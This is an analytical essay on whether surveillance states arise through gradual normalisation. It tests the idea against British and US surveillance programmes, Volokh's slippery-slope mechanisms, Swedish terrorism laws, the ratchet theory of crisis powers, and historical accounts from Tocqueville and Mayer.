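# Surveillance states and the gradual normalisation of technological control

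## What gradual normalisation means and what would count against it

Gradual normalisation is the process by which people come to treat a large change as ordinary because it reaches them in small steps. Writers on politics and technology use the idea to explain how a country could become a surveillance state without many of its citizens ever objecting. A surveillance state routinely collects, links and acts on records about most of its population, not only about suspects. In the usual account, a government introduces a camera network or a database for a purpose that most people support. People get used to it, so the next measure looks small, and so does the one after that. There is no rupture, meaning a datable public break such as a coup or a suspended constitution, that people could recognise and resist at the time. By the time someone adds up the measures, it is too late to undo them.

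Murakami Wood and Webster (2009) argue in *Living in Surveillance Societies* that arrangements once thought temporary or even unacceptable become mundane, and may then go unchallenged. They draw on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who described how emergency powers spread until people expect them as a normal way of governing. But their thesis is weaker than the popular one, because they call normalisation an "always incomplete" process that officials and companies have to keep reinforcing and that other people contest.

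The popular thesis contains four claims:

1. Harms arrive in steps.
2. People come to accept them.
3. They become hard to reverse.
4. No rupture is needed.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A state can build a system all at once, and people can then get used to it. People can resent a measure for decades and still be unable to remove it. A series of small, popular measures can be repealed after an election. And a country might take every step without anyone using the records against the opposition until after a coup. The first claim is the easiest to document, so evidence for it can be mistaken for evidence for the other three.

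### Four stages of surveillance

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to a particular person or group for a particular reason, and treats it as ethically neutral until one knows details such as its cause and means. This definition fits a detective following a suspect better than a database that records everyone and is later used to identify suspects. The *Information Commissioner's report to Parliament on the state of surveillance* (2010), which academics from the Surveillance Studies Network wrote for the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has a definition that fits such databases better. It defines surveillance as gathering and using information about individuals to make decisions that affect their life chances.

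Surveillance can be divided into four stages. Collecting is making a record. Linking is joining it to other records or to a list of names. Analysing is searching, scoring or reading the result. Acting is doing something to a person because of it, such as stopping their car or refusing them a benefit.

Suppose a police force uses cameras on a main road to read number plates and compares the plates with a list of stolen cars. One day it adds a second list, of vehicles seen near political demonstrations. It installs no new cameras and keeps no extra records of passing traffic, and a driver would notice nothing, but linking the plates to the new list lets the police stop people on their way to a protest. Someone who measured surveillance by counting cameras would miss this change. The example is simplified, but the 2010 report did cite the use of plate-reader data in controlling protests.

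Collection can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights looked back at two earlier cases in which it had accepted bulk interception, the mass capture of communications crossing a border. The regimes in those cases appeared similar to the British one now before it, but in the decade or more since, people had moved much of their lives online, so the same kind of power captured far more of what they did.

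The judgment also shows why it matters which stage counts as the harm. The British government argued that the only meaningful interference with privacy came when someone selected communications for examination. On that view, years of collecting are not a step towards anything. The Court disagreed, dividing bulk interception into four stages of its own (interception and initial retention, automated searching, examination by an analyst, and use or sharing of the product) and holding that the right to privacy applies at every stage, with the intrusion increasing at each. I doubt a study of "steps" can avoid taking a side on this question.

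### The frog, and two kinds of normalisation

Writers who make the gradualist argument often cite the boiling frog. In the story, a frog dropped into hot water jumps out, while a frog in cool water that warms slowly stays until it dies. Nineteenth-century physiologists tested this. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz found that a frog without a brain stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to escape at about 25 °C. Heinzmann tested both kinds of frog in 1872 and reported that even an intact one would stay if the heating was slow enough. Carl Fratscher got the same result in 1875. The American biologist William Sedgwick later attributed the disagreement to the speed of heating, since Goltz had heated his water by about 3.8 °C a minute and Heinzmann by less than 0.2 °C.

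Modern biologists mostly reject the story. They now measure the temperature at which a frog leaves. *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use* describes warming each animal in a metal box with a movable lid and noting its last body temperature before it gets out. In juvenile bullfrogs, according to *Heat-Induced Hatching* (2025), faster warming was associated with a higher limit of physical tolerance but did not change the temperature at which the frogs chose to leave. Fratscher heated his frogs even more slowly, so the bullfrog tests don't quite repeat his experiment.

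Even if Fratscher had been right about frogs, it wouldn't matter for politics. Unlike a frog, which has only its own body to go by, people can use old laws and newspapers to compare this year with ten years ago, though they can also be misled or outvoted. Finding out whether people overlook slow change takes experiments on people, which psychologists have run. The story also assumes that the water becomes lethal, whereas much of the political dispute is about whether the changes will end in serious harm.

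Two ideas, both more careful than the boiling frog story, are often cited alongside it. Creeping normality is the acceptance of a major change because it came in small, often unnoticed increments. The scientist Jared Diamond used it to explain how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last trees without noticing the loss of the forest, which took decades. The mechanism is a baseline shift, in which people judge a change against the recent past instead of the original state. Normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the process by which people inside an organisation depart from an existing standard, no disaster follows, and the departure becomes normal practice. Vaughan's original case was the run-up to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

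A researcher would look for creeping normality in what the public thinks is normal, and for normalisation of deviance in a gap between an agency's written rules and its practice. That gap could exist without the public knowing about it.

### Two reference events: 2004 and 2013

In August 2004 Richard Thomas, then the UK's Information Commissioner, told *The Times* that he was anxious that Britain should not "sleepwalk into a surveillance society". *Sleepwalking into a surveillance society?*, a summary by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists the three projects that, taken together, worried him: a national identity card scheme with everyone's fingerprints, a population database at the Office for National Statistics, and a proposed database of all children from birth to 18. He did not oppose identity cards as such, but he complained that the government kept changing its account of what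 they were for, from terrorism to immigration to public services.

Interviewed by Solomon and Stenson (2007) in *'Drawing the line' and 'applying the brakes'*, Thomas said that no sinister powers were trying to build an Orwellian state, but that people might one day look back and wonder how they had got there. He also said that hidden surveillance worried him most, and that Britain's street cameras, which he put at 4.2 million or more, were extremely popular.

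The warning is hard to refute because nobody could say when it had come true. In November 2006 Thomas told a conference that Britain was waking up to a surveillance society "already all around us" (Statewatch, *UK: Waking up in the surveillance society*, 2006). Two years later, the legal news service Out-Law reported that a committee of MPs still saw only a danger that Britain could become one. The academics' 2010 update for the Information Commissioner's Office called the warning "no less cogent" than before and allowed that such a society might already exist, but said there was no evidence of a police state or a conspiracy.

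The second event began on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* published the first of the documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The document was a secret court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its call records every day, including those of local calls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2013), a digital rights group, noted that the order did not cover the content of calls or subscribers' names. An unnamed US official defended the practice without confirming *The Guardian*'s report, according to DW's *NSA snooping on US phone calls*.

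The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent US agency with access to classified material, later reported that under the programme the NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain phone companies. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when, and for how long. An analyst could start from a number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism and retrieve its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had a hundred contacts and none overlapped, these three steps would take in about a million numbers.

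Other documents concerned the internet. *Annex 7* of David Anderson's 2015 review of British surveillance powers summarises the main programmes as the documents described them. Under PRISM, the NSA collected emails, chats, photos and other data from nine US internet companies. Under UPSTREAM, it took communications from the cables that carry internet traffic. Under TEMPORA, the British agency GCHQ tapped undersea cables landing in the UK, 46 of them in 2012, and held content for three days and metadata (data about who communicated with whom, and when) for up to 30. Only PRISM has been officially confirmed; the British government neither confirms nor denies the rest. *Chapter 7* of the same review sorts the main allegations into bulk collection, tools for searching the results, cooperation with service providers, hacking methods, and sharing between agencies. Almost all of this belongs to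 the first three stages of surveillance, and the leaks revealed much less about what governments had done to particular people with the information.

### Why people stayed calm

Those who believe in gradual normalisation see public calm about surveillance as a sign that people's standards have shifted. Two rival explanations could account for that calm even if standards have not changed.

One alternative explanation is that people feared a harm, saw that it did not come, and changed their minds on good evidence rather than getting used to something bad. The phone records programme gives this some support, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found rule violations over the years but no significant intentional misuse, and no sign of bad faith by the officials involved. Someone who had expected the NSA to use the records against political opponents would have reason to worry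 less after reading this.

The other explanation is secrecy. The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001 and the public found out in June 2013, so for more than eleven years people could not accept or reject the programme. Chris Huhne, who sat in the British cabinet until 2012, said that even the cabinet was told nothing about PRISM or TEMPORA. Congress twice extended the relevant section of the Patriot Act while the NSA programme was running, but the Board rejected the inference that Congress had thereby approved it, partly because accepting that inference would undermine the public's ability to know what the law is.

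Secrecy also limits the first explanation. The Board could report no deliberate misuse because it had classified briefings and documents. Ordinary phone users had none of this before 2013, so that evidence can't have been what kept them calm. The European Court of Human Rights made a related point, that the need for secrecy in bulk interception leaves little or no information in public.

Street cameras are a better place to look for real acceptance because people can see them, but even they don't fit the gradualist account neatly. Murakami Wood and Webster found a good deal of enthusiasm for cameras and little opposition outside universities, even though official and independent assessments had repeatedly found them of limited use in preventing crime. They suggested that cameras reassure people that something is being done, and that many people imagine someone watching out for them. Footage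 of the toddler James Bulger being led away by his killers increased demand for cameras, although the cameras had failed to prevent the crime. If people wanted cameras from early on, there was no initial objection for small steps to wear down.

### What would count for and against each claim

Testing the claim that harms arrive in steps requires a dated record of what a state could do at the start, what it could do at the end, and how much each measure added. Many separate measures that each added a little would support the claim, while one decision that accounts for most of the change would count against it. The most famous case counts against it, because the NSA moved to bulk collection of phone records within months of the September 11 attacks. Only the legal authority came in stages, first from presidential authorisations renewed every 30 to 45 days and then, from May 2006, from court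 orders renewed about every 90 days. This looks more like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance than Diamond's vanishing forest, because the Board concluded that the programme bore "almost no resemblance" to what the statute described, while officials and judges kept renewing it in good faith. But any history looks gradual if it is divided finely enough, so a researcher has to decide how big a step is before examining the record.

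People can accept a measure only if they know about it, so the best evidence of gradual acceptance would be people who know about a measure and view it more favourably after living with it, when nothing new has emerged about its benefits or harms. Steady dislike would count against the claim, as would approval from the start. An outcry when a measure is disclosed would suggest that people had been calm because they didn't know about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of shoppers who happily sign up for a loyalty card but might object strongly on learning that the shop had been tracking customers without cards through their credit card payments.

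The third claim is lock-in, which means that the people living under an arrangement can no longer realistically reverse it. The evidence for lock-in is serious attempts at reversal that fail, or repeals that leave the data and equipment in use. A measure's survival is not enough, since people may have kept it because they want it. Successful repeals count against the claim. In at least one prominent case, Congress barred the bulk collection of phone records, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later recorded.

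The fourth claim could mean that a country can lose its freedom without any datable break, or that this is how it usually happens. A single well-documented case would establish the weaker version. The stronger version would require a count of many cases, including those where the loss of freedom stopped, and it would be wrong if severe abuse nearly always followed a coup, an invasion or a suspended constitution. Thomas's own comparisons fit the stronger version poorly. He pointed to Spain and eastern Europe as places that had experienced governments with too much power and too much information, but Franco took power by winning a civil war, and most of the communist governments of eastern Europe were established in the wake of Soviet occupation. Governments may still build databases through small, accepted steps, and people willing to misuse them may then gain control through a sudden break.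 In that case the fourth claim would be false, but Thomas would still have had good reason to worry about the databases.

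## Arguments about how one small step leads to the next

Small steps matter as a sequence only if the early ones make the later ones more likely, and a slippery slope mechanism is a specific way this happens. Without such a mechanism, a voter who likes street cameras but dislikes face recognition can support the cameras now and vote against face recognition if anyone proposes it.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) classifies the ways one measure can lead to another. He writes for someone who finds a first measure, A, appealing but strongly opposes a further measure, B. He defines a slippery slope as any case where A materially raises the chance that other people will bring about B, whether through logic, psychology or money, and in many short steps or one sharp one. Even if there is a sensible line between A and B, the people who decide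 later may not draw it there.

Volokh concedes that slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters had unlimited time, complete rationality and tidy preferences, since a later step that was unpopular before the first one would still be unpopular afterwards. Most of the mechanisms he describes work because real voters don't meet these conditions.

### Volokh's mechanisms

His surveillance example is a plan to put police video cameras on street lamps. Under A, the police wipe the tapes after 24 hours and have no face recognition software. Under B, they keep the tapes permanently and add face recognition, which would make it much easier to track the government's enemies.

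Adopting A can lead to B by making B cheap, since the city has already bought thousands of cameras, wired them up and protected them from vandals. Volokh imagines an electorate in which 20% oppose any police cameras, 20% want A but not B, and 60% want B but would settle for A. Of the people who like cameras, 30% would refuse to pay for a new system. With no cameras in place, B would lose with 42% of the vote, while A would pass with 56%. A few years later the cameras are up, nobody objects to the cost any more, and B passes with 60%, even though no voter has changed their mind about surveillance.

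An earlier measure, A, can make a later one, B, easier to adopt for reasons other than money. Running A teaches officials how to run such a system, which may reassure voters who liked B in theory but expected the government to bungle it. A can also remove a legal obstacle to B. American police can't search every home for guns without violating the Fourth Amendment. But if owners have had to register their guns and the legislature later bans them, an entry in the register may be enough for a judge to issue a search warrant.

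Volokh treats lowered cost as a special case of what he calls multi-peaked preferences. The options can be ordered from no cameras to cameras only to cameras with face recognition. Most people have a favourite and like the other options less the further they are from it. But someone might think that cameras are a waste of money and also that a city which has bought them should get full use out of them. That person prefers either extreme to cameras only, and if enough people agree, the cameras-only policy won't last. A sense of fairness can have the same effect. Some voters who would rather have no school vouchers would still prefer vouchers for every private school to vouchers that exclude religious ones.

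Sometimes one step leads to the next because the first works badly. Volokh wrote a newspaper article in favour of red-light cameras, which photograph a car's number plate and its driver. Some readers pointed out that drivers could avoid identification by wearing floppy hats and large sunglasses. The legislature would then face pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever had been driving. Many people would have called that unfair beforehand, but they might accept it once they saw drivers escaping fines. Volokh didn't mind fining owners, but he admitted that he had never considered this "enforcement need" slope when he recommended the cameras.

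Volokh then turns to attitudes, where he describes the mechanism most people have in mind when they talk about normalisation. People who haven't thought hard about an issue often take the existence of a law as evidence that the law is right. This can be reasonable, since they have other things to do and may trust that legislators or judges looked into it. In *Smith v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court let the police record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. Some twenty years later, after the September 11 attacks, Congress considered similar powers over email addresses and web pages. Most people on both sides argued about how closely the internet resembled the telephone, and few said the telephone ruling had been wrong.

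People can also infer a principle from a law that is broader than the law's purpose. Some will conclude from red-light cameras that the police may photograph drivers who are breaking the law, and others that the government may record anything people do in public, which would also justify cameras on every street. Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, describe a similar structure in which theories influence which rules people choose and rules influence their decisions. On this account, someone who accepts a broad theory to defend one camera may later find that it supports rules they never wanted.

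Passing a law also changes which options people compare. In an experiment that Volokh cites, half the subjects chose a mid-range photographic camera over a cheap one, but 72% chose it when the experimenters added an expensive model. Similarly, once a city has street cameras, "no cameras" may drop out of the debate, and face recognition may look moderate next to something more extreme.

Small change tolerance could lead the public to put up with a long series of minor measures without ever coming to approve of them. Voters have limited time and would rather spend it on big questions, and journalists don't want to write about the sixth step in a series. Anyone who fights a minor measure also risks looking like a fanatic. If the measure's supporters care a lot and don't mind seeming insistent, they'll usually win.

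Finally, A can shift political power. A new enforcement agency employs people who tend to want broader laws to enforce. A law can also change the size of the groups that vote on the next one. Volokh imagines an electorate split evenly between gun owners, who oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and non-owners, who support it by 75 to 25. The ban fails, with 52.5% against. If costly training requirements then reduce owners to 40% of the public, opposition drops to 47% and the ban can pass, though neither group has changed its views. Even without such a shift, winning on A can make a movement look strong, which makes legislators more reluctant to oppose it on B.

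Volokh supports all this mainly with hypothetical cases. He had wanted to use case studies, but found it very hard to tell whether one step had caused the next or whether the next would have happened anyway. He finds only two of six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation fairly plausible, and both involve lowered costs. A study of surveillance that looked only for changes in public attitudes could therefore miss the most likely mechanisms.

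### A vote among 100 people

To see the role of multi-peaked preferences, suppose that 100 voters in a town are choosing between no cameras (0), cameras only (A) and cameras with face recognition (B).

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | A | B |
| 20 | 0 | B | A |
| 25 | A | 0 | B |
| 35 | B | A | 0 |

A hypothetical town of 100 voters chooses cameras without face recognition over no cameras by 60 to 40. Someone then proposes adding face recognition. The proposal passes by 55 to 45, with votes from the 35 people who wanted it all along and the 20 who rank cameras alone last. Yet if the town had voted directly between cameras with face recognition and no cameras, no cameras would have won by 65 to 35.

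The result depends on the 20 voters who rank A, the middle option, last. If they ranked it second, A would beat B by 65 to 35 and the town would stop there. Anyone who suspects this kind of slope can therefore check for it with a survey.

If 65 voters prefer no cameras to B, however, B is stable only if something blocks repeal. Otherwise, they can vote to scrap the system, and someone could then propose A again, win by 60 to 40, and start the process over. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which every option loses to some other option.

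Requiring a supermajority for any change wouldn't protect B from repeal with these numbers, because a threshold high enough to stop 65 votes for repeal would also have stopped A, which got 60. But money already spent can protect B. Suppose the 20 voters who rank 0 first and B second mainly object to the expense. Once the town has paid for the cameras, scrapping them won't get the money back, so these voters now prefer B to 0. Repeal then gets only 45 votes to B's 55. Even if only 15 of the 20 switch, repeal gets 50 votes, which isn't a majority.

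This kind of lock-in lasts only as long as the equipment. When the cameras wear out and the town has to buy new ones, people can again object to the cost, and repeal could then pass. A town that replaces its cameras a few at a time may never face that choice, because no single purchase is large enough to reopen the question.

The 25 voters who want cameras but not face recognition should vote against cameras alone (A), their favourite option, if they expect A to lead to cameras with face recognition (B). A then gets only 35 votes, and these voters get no cameras, their second choice, instead of B, their last. But the town has rejected a measure that 60 of its 100 voters preferred to having no cameras. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. One of his remedies is a constitutional right that rules out B, so that people who fear B can safely vote for A. A strong right to privacy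 could therefore make it easier for a town to install cameras.

### Steps too small to resist

The voters in that example compare every option. To see the effect of small change tolerance, suppose instead that a set of measures will do 100 units of harm in total, and that people resist any harm above 15. If the government introduces everything at once, they resist. If it takes ten steps of 10 units each, and people judge each step on its own, they never resist. If they add up the steps, they resist at the second, when the total reaches 20. Whether gradual introduction avoids resistance therefore depends on whether people judge each step or the total, which experiments can test.

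A government that understood this could deliberately divide the harm into slices, and seven slices of a little over 14 units would be enough. This is known as salami tactics, a phrase from Hungary, where the communist leader Mátyás Rákosi described cutting away rival parties like slices of salami after the Second World War.

Volokh gives milder examples from American politics. Pete Shields, the founder of the lobby group Handgun Control, told *The New Yorker* in 1976 that his side would have to take one step at a time, first slowing the production and sale of handguns, then registering them, then making possession illegal for almost everyone. Announcing such a plan gives opponents a reason to fight the first step, and Volokh thinks voters can reasonably oppose a modest proposal if its backers are known to want much more. That advice is of little use when there is no plan, as Richard Thomas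 thought was the case in Britain. Falling costs and wandering attention can lead from one step to the next without anyone intending it.

Now suppose that people do add up the harm from each step, but each step also makes resistance riskier, perhaps because the police can now identify the organisers of a protest. Each step does 10 units of harm. People will tolerate 15 units at first, and each completed step raises that limit by 5. At the second step, the total harm and the limit are both 20, so people wait. At the third, the harm is 30 and the limit is 25, so they resist. If each completed step raises the limit by 9 instead, they don't resist until the seventh, when the harm is 70 and the limit is 69. If each raises it by 10, they never resist, because the limit rises as fast as the harm.

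In that last case, people know exactly what is happening and hate all of it. An observer would see ten measures and no protests, the same as if people had forgotten how things used to be. The observer could distinguish the two situations only with a poll that people trusted enough to answer honestly.

People who could look ahead would resist at the first step, when resistance is easiest, even if they weren't sure what was coming. Suppose they think that either all nine remaining steps will follow or none will. The expected harm is then 10 units plus 90 times the chance that the rest will follow, which exceeds 15 when that chance is above one in eighteen. But if the chance is about one in eighteen, then about seventeen out of eighteen such measures would have stopped at the first step, so people who reasoned this way would block many harmless measures. The model also leaves out any good the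 measures do, so it can't be used to decide when resistance is worthwhile.

### Function creep and Sweden's terrorism powers

Function creep usually means using a system or dataset for purposes beyond the original ones. The AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to company grounds, which an employer might later use to track attendance or check whether people are wearing face masks.

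Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications a year use the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system is properly there to do. The system starts doing a different kind of thing, and people don't acknowledge how different it is. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, this lack of acknowledgement separates function creep from innovation, because the worry is partly that a change that needed discussion didn't get it.

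Koops's definition of function creep is narrower than the usual one because it requires the change to be imperceptible. If a police force quietly compares number plates with a list of cars seen near demonstrations, both definitions apply. If parliament approves the same list after a long public debate, the system still has a new purpose, but it's hard to call the change imperceptible. Koops also notes that the term is pejorative, so people who call something function creep are partly demanding the debate that didn't happen.

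Sweden has a long record of this kind of expansion, which the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 law covered foreigners whom the state believed to be members of terrorist organisations but could not deport because they might face persecution. With a court order, the authorities could tap their phones to prevent terrorism, without the usual requirement that they suspect a crime. The law usually applied to no more than three people a year. Legislators acknowledged that it departed from established standards and said it was acceptable only because it covered so few people.

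After the murder of the prime minister, Olof Palme, in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending these powers to Swedish citizens and other foreigners. It refused, saying that further exceptions were "out of the question". A second inquiry also refused the following year, although it recognised that terrorist acts remained frequent. In 2007, after the September 11 attacks and the bombings in Madrid and London, a new law gave the Swedish Security Service much wider powers of preventive surveillance. The government cited the 1973 rules as a precedent.

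A later Swedish law, from 2012, let law enforcement agencies obtain past communications metadata, including where a phone had been, without going to a court. The agencies could authorise the requests themselves until 2019, when Sweden transferred that power to prosecutors because of a ruling by the EU's top court. Naarttijärvi found that legislators had kept treating metadata as much less sensitive than the content of calls, and had reused the same analysis almost word for word for years, even though metadata had changed from the numbers someone called from a landline in the 1960s to data that could reveal a person's movements minute by minute by 2012.

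Naarttijärvi is especially worried about what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which a government removes the limits on a power without changing its purpose. In 2008 Sweden allowed its signals intelligence agency to tap fibre-optic cables that cross the border. After a fierce public backlash, the government kept the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. In 2013 it let them do so, but barred them from receiving intelligence about matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 it removed that bar and instead restricted how they could use the intelligence in investigations.

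The limit set in 1973 held for 34 years and survived two proposals to move it, so this history is not one of steady expansion. The limit changed after a series of terrorist attacks, and Naarttijärvi says most Western states moved in the same direction. Sweden might well have passed the 2007 law even without the 1973 law, but the record shows that the government used the old law to make the new one look ordinary. The cable-tapping case is better evidence for gradualism, since the public noticed the original measure, objected and won real limits, which later amendments loosened. Naarttijärvi thinks such amendments attract less attention because they are so technical.

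### Whether people can still stop later

A common objection to slippery slope arguments is that a society that can draw a line now can also draw one later. Volokh quotes the philosopher Wibren van der Burg's version: "If we can stop now, we will be able to stop in the future". On this view, people who trust their democracy should judge each measure on its merits.

Volokh replies that the word "we" covers different people. In the town with 100 voters, 65 would have voted against B when there were no cameras, but only 45 do once the choice is between A and B. The 25 voters who wanted cameras alone still do, but they are now outnumbered. An expiry clause on B wouldn't help them once the town had paid for the cameras, because voters would renew B by 55 to 45.

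The objection is still a good answer to the claim that a slide is inevitable. The Swedish committees of the late 1980s considered a further step and rejected it, which is consistent with the objection. The objection also works well when A does not affect the choice about B, as with many ordinary laws.

It works less well when A reduces people's ability to refuse. In the resistance model, people who could easily have stopped the first step may find the eighth too dangerous to oppose. In Sweden, parliament could still have rejected the 2007 law but was no longer willing to. Legislators were right to reconsider if they had learned that terrorism was a greater danger than they had thought. But if they supported the law because an older one made it look normal, this is the kind of change that people worry about when they warn of normalisation.

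### Crises and the ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs thinks government power grows mainly through emergencies. In his book *Crisis and Leviathan*, and later in his 1995 talk *Robert Higgs on the Rise and Fall of Leviathan*, he describes a ratchet in which governments take powers in a crisis and don't give all of them back when it ends. If a government's power rose from 10 to 20 during a war and fell to 14 afterwards, it would start the next crisis at 14.

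Economists often tested this idea on public spending and rejected it when a crisis had no lasting effect on the trend. Higgs answers, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that the most important legacies of a crisis are institutional and ideological. He cites a biography of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. According to its author, wartime service gave a generation of ambitious Americans "a taste for power", and they took their new contacts and beliefs back to their law offices and classrooms. Many of them went on to run American foreign policy. His argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any crisis will affect somebody's beliefs. A fair test would be to name a particular power in advance and check whether the government gave it up.

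The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reject the ratchet as an argument against giving governments more freedom in a crisis. They don't deny that crises increase executive power, and Vermeule (2008) wrote that this usually happens. They object that the theory lacks an explanation of what lets powers rise and then keeps them from falling. It must also assume that people agree to emergency powers without considering how long those powers will last. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights may have grown as well.

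Unless something sustains them, emergency powers should recede when the emergency ends, and they often do. During the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln's government held people without the right to challenge their detention in court. Lincoln wrote in 1863 that he could no more believe Americans would permanently lose this right than that a sick man would acquire a lasting taste for emetics, drugs that make people vomit. The right returned after the war. More recently, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

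Volokh's work partly supplies the missing mechanism. A crisis can leave behind equipment that the government has already paid for and staff who want to keep their jobs. This would make the ratchet stronger for databases and camera networks than for legal permissions such as Lincoln's, which leave little behind when they lapse. It would be a tendency at most, since Congress ended the NSA's programme despite its plentiful equipment. Cameras are also just as hard to get rid of when a town bought them in a quiet year, so Volokh's mechanisms don't show that Higgs is right to emphasise crises.

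Emergencies can also overlap. One paper in a set on the ratchet, introduced by Hall (2025), extends the idea to "compounded" crises and applies it to nuclear weapons. If a second emergency begins before the first has ended, there may be no normal period in which the first emergency's powers can recede.

Evidence of a ratchet, meaning that powers are hard to reverse once adopted, only weakly supports the theory of gradual normalisation. Wars and terrorist attacks are public events that can be dated, and the powers that follow them often come in one large step. The difficulty of reversing those powers is therefore little evidence that small, unnoticed steps led to them.

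Lasting changes are not always bad. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, credit the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves and the Great Depression with social security. They add that countries often extend the vote during or after wars, because it is hard to deny the vote to people who have been asked to fight.

Slippery slopes in peacetime can have good results too. In 1999 Vermont's highest court required the state to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage, partly because the legislature had already let such couples adopt children and banned discrimination based on sexual orientation. Volokh notes that people who had warned that modest gay rights laws would lead to gay marriage were right about the slope, though many would welcome where it led. He thinks some people will call desensitisation what others call learning from experience. If someone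 likes a first step but opposes a later one it might lead to, he suggests they consider supporting the first step anyway if they have doubts about their opposition to the later one and are fairly confident that whatever persuades their fellow citizens to accept it would persuade them too.

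## Arguments that a lasting loss of freedom needs no visible break

Slippery slope mechanisms can lead a country from one measure to the next, and money already spent can keep those measures in place for a while, but neither makes a loss of freedom permanent. Sweden's parliament, for example, could repeal its surveillance laws next year. Some writers go further and argue that a free country could lose its freedom permanently without any rupture. Earlier writers thought citizens would get out of the habit of governing themselves, or would wait too long to resist. More recent ones argue that governments will stop needing their citizens' cooperation.

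### Mild despotism

In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described a kind of oppression that he thought was too new to have a name. A Roman emperor could take a subject's property or life on a whim, but he had little control over most people's daily lives. Tocqueville thought no ancient ruler had the information or the administrators to supervise everyone. He thought a modern democratic government might have both, and that it would use them gently. It would keep people safe, provide for their needs and cover society with a "net-work of small complicated rules". It would seldom force people to act, but it would constantly hold them back.

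Tocqueville thought small rules were more dangerous than large ones. When a government demands obedience only rarely and on important matters, the burden falls on a few people, whereas minor rules affect everyone every day. These rules don't provoke resistance, so people keep giving way until they lose the ability to think and act for themselves. They still vote, but Tocqueville doubted that people with no practice in governing themselves could choose good governors.

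This differs from a baseline shift because Tocqueville's citizens might remember that their grandparents ran the local school and still not know how to run one. To test his theory, a researcher would have to study whether people still form associations and manage local affairs, as well as what they consider normal. Tocqueville recommended associations and local self-government as protection, along with a free press and strong courts.

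Tocqueville didn't expect the combination of an elected government and a despotic administration to last. He called it a "short-lived monster" and expected the nation either to create freer institutions or to submit to a single master. He also expected the rulers of democracies to be guardians rather than tyrants, and violent periods to be rare and brief. Hitler nevertheless came to power in Germany, which had elections and an educated public in the early 1930s.

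### Waiting for a shock

An often quoted account of living through a gradual loss of freedom appears in *They Thought They Were Free* (1955), by the American journalist Milton Mayer. The speaker is a philologist, a colleague of Mayer's who said he had opposed Nazism in principle, and is not one of the ten former Nazis Mayer had interviewed in the town of Marburg. Each step, he said, was only a little worse than the one before. "You wait for one great shocking occasion", expecting others to join you in resisting when it comes, but it never does. He thought millions of people would have been shocked if the gassing of the Jews in 1943 had come straight after the "German Firm" stickers in the windows of non-Jewish shops in 1933.

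Part of this is a baseline shift, since he says each step prepared people not to be shocked by the next. But he also describes a coordination problem. He sensed that something was wrong, but he didn't want to act alone, and colleagues called anyone who worried an alarmist. Suppose each of 1,000 professors would protest if they expected at least 100 others to protest. They may all be appalled and still not protest, because one more small measure gives them no reason to expect that the others will act now. A coup might give them that reason, because everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. Gradual change could therefore prevent resistance even among people whose standards haven't changed.

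The ten interviews are recollections, recorded several years after a lost war, by men who had reasons to make their choices look natural. All ten came from the lower middle class of one town of about 20,000 people. Mayer's German was poor and the men spoke no English. He didn't tell them that he was Jewish or that he had read their official files. His daughter, quoted by The Good Men Project, thought his bad German helped, because having to repeat themselves in simple words made the men feel relaxed and even superior. Interviews like these can suggest how people came to accept the regime. But Mayer had no comparison group of similar people who resisted or left, so he couldn't show why these men accepted it when others didn't. Most of the ten also remembered the Nazi years fondly. As the philologist pointed out, such men had never opposed National Socialism in principle, so they had much less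 to get used to than he did.

Germany also had datable breaks, but people like the philologist didn't take them as the signal to act. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, a decree suspended basic civil liberties, and in March the Enabling Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The philologist himself said that the Nazis never dared to attempt the "final solution" until they saw during the war that they could get away with it, and that the war made dissent far more dangerous.

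### Why rulers have needed other people

The more recent arguments depend less on what citizens notice. They start from how little a ruler can do alone. To ban a party, a government needs clerks to list its members, police to arrest them, judges to convict them and taxpayers to fund it all. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own soldiers by their opinion. The economist Ludwig von Mises, quoted by Bryan Caplan (2008), went further and said that any politician, even an autocrat, who antagonises public opinion is doomed to failure. That is too strong, since hated governments have lasted for decades, but a ruler does need enough people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse.

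A government can know a great deal about its opponents and still fail to stop them if people aren't willing to act on that information. East Germany's government had plenty of information about its opponents, and its secret police, the Stasi, knew about the protests in Leipzig. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched there while thousands of armed men stood ready. Their commanders decided not to attack so large a crowd, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened.

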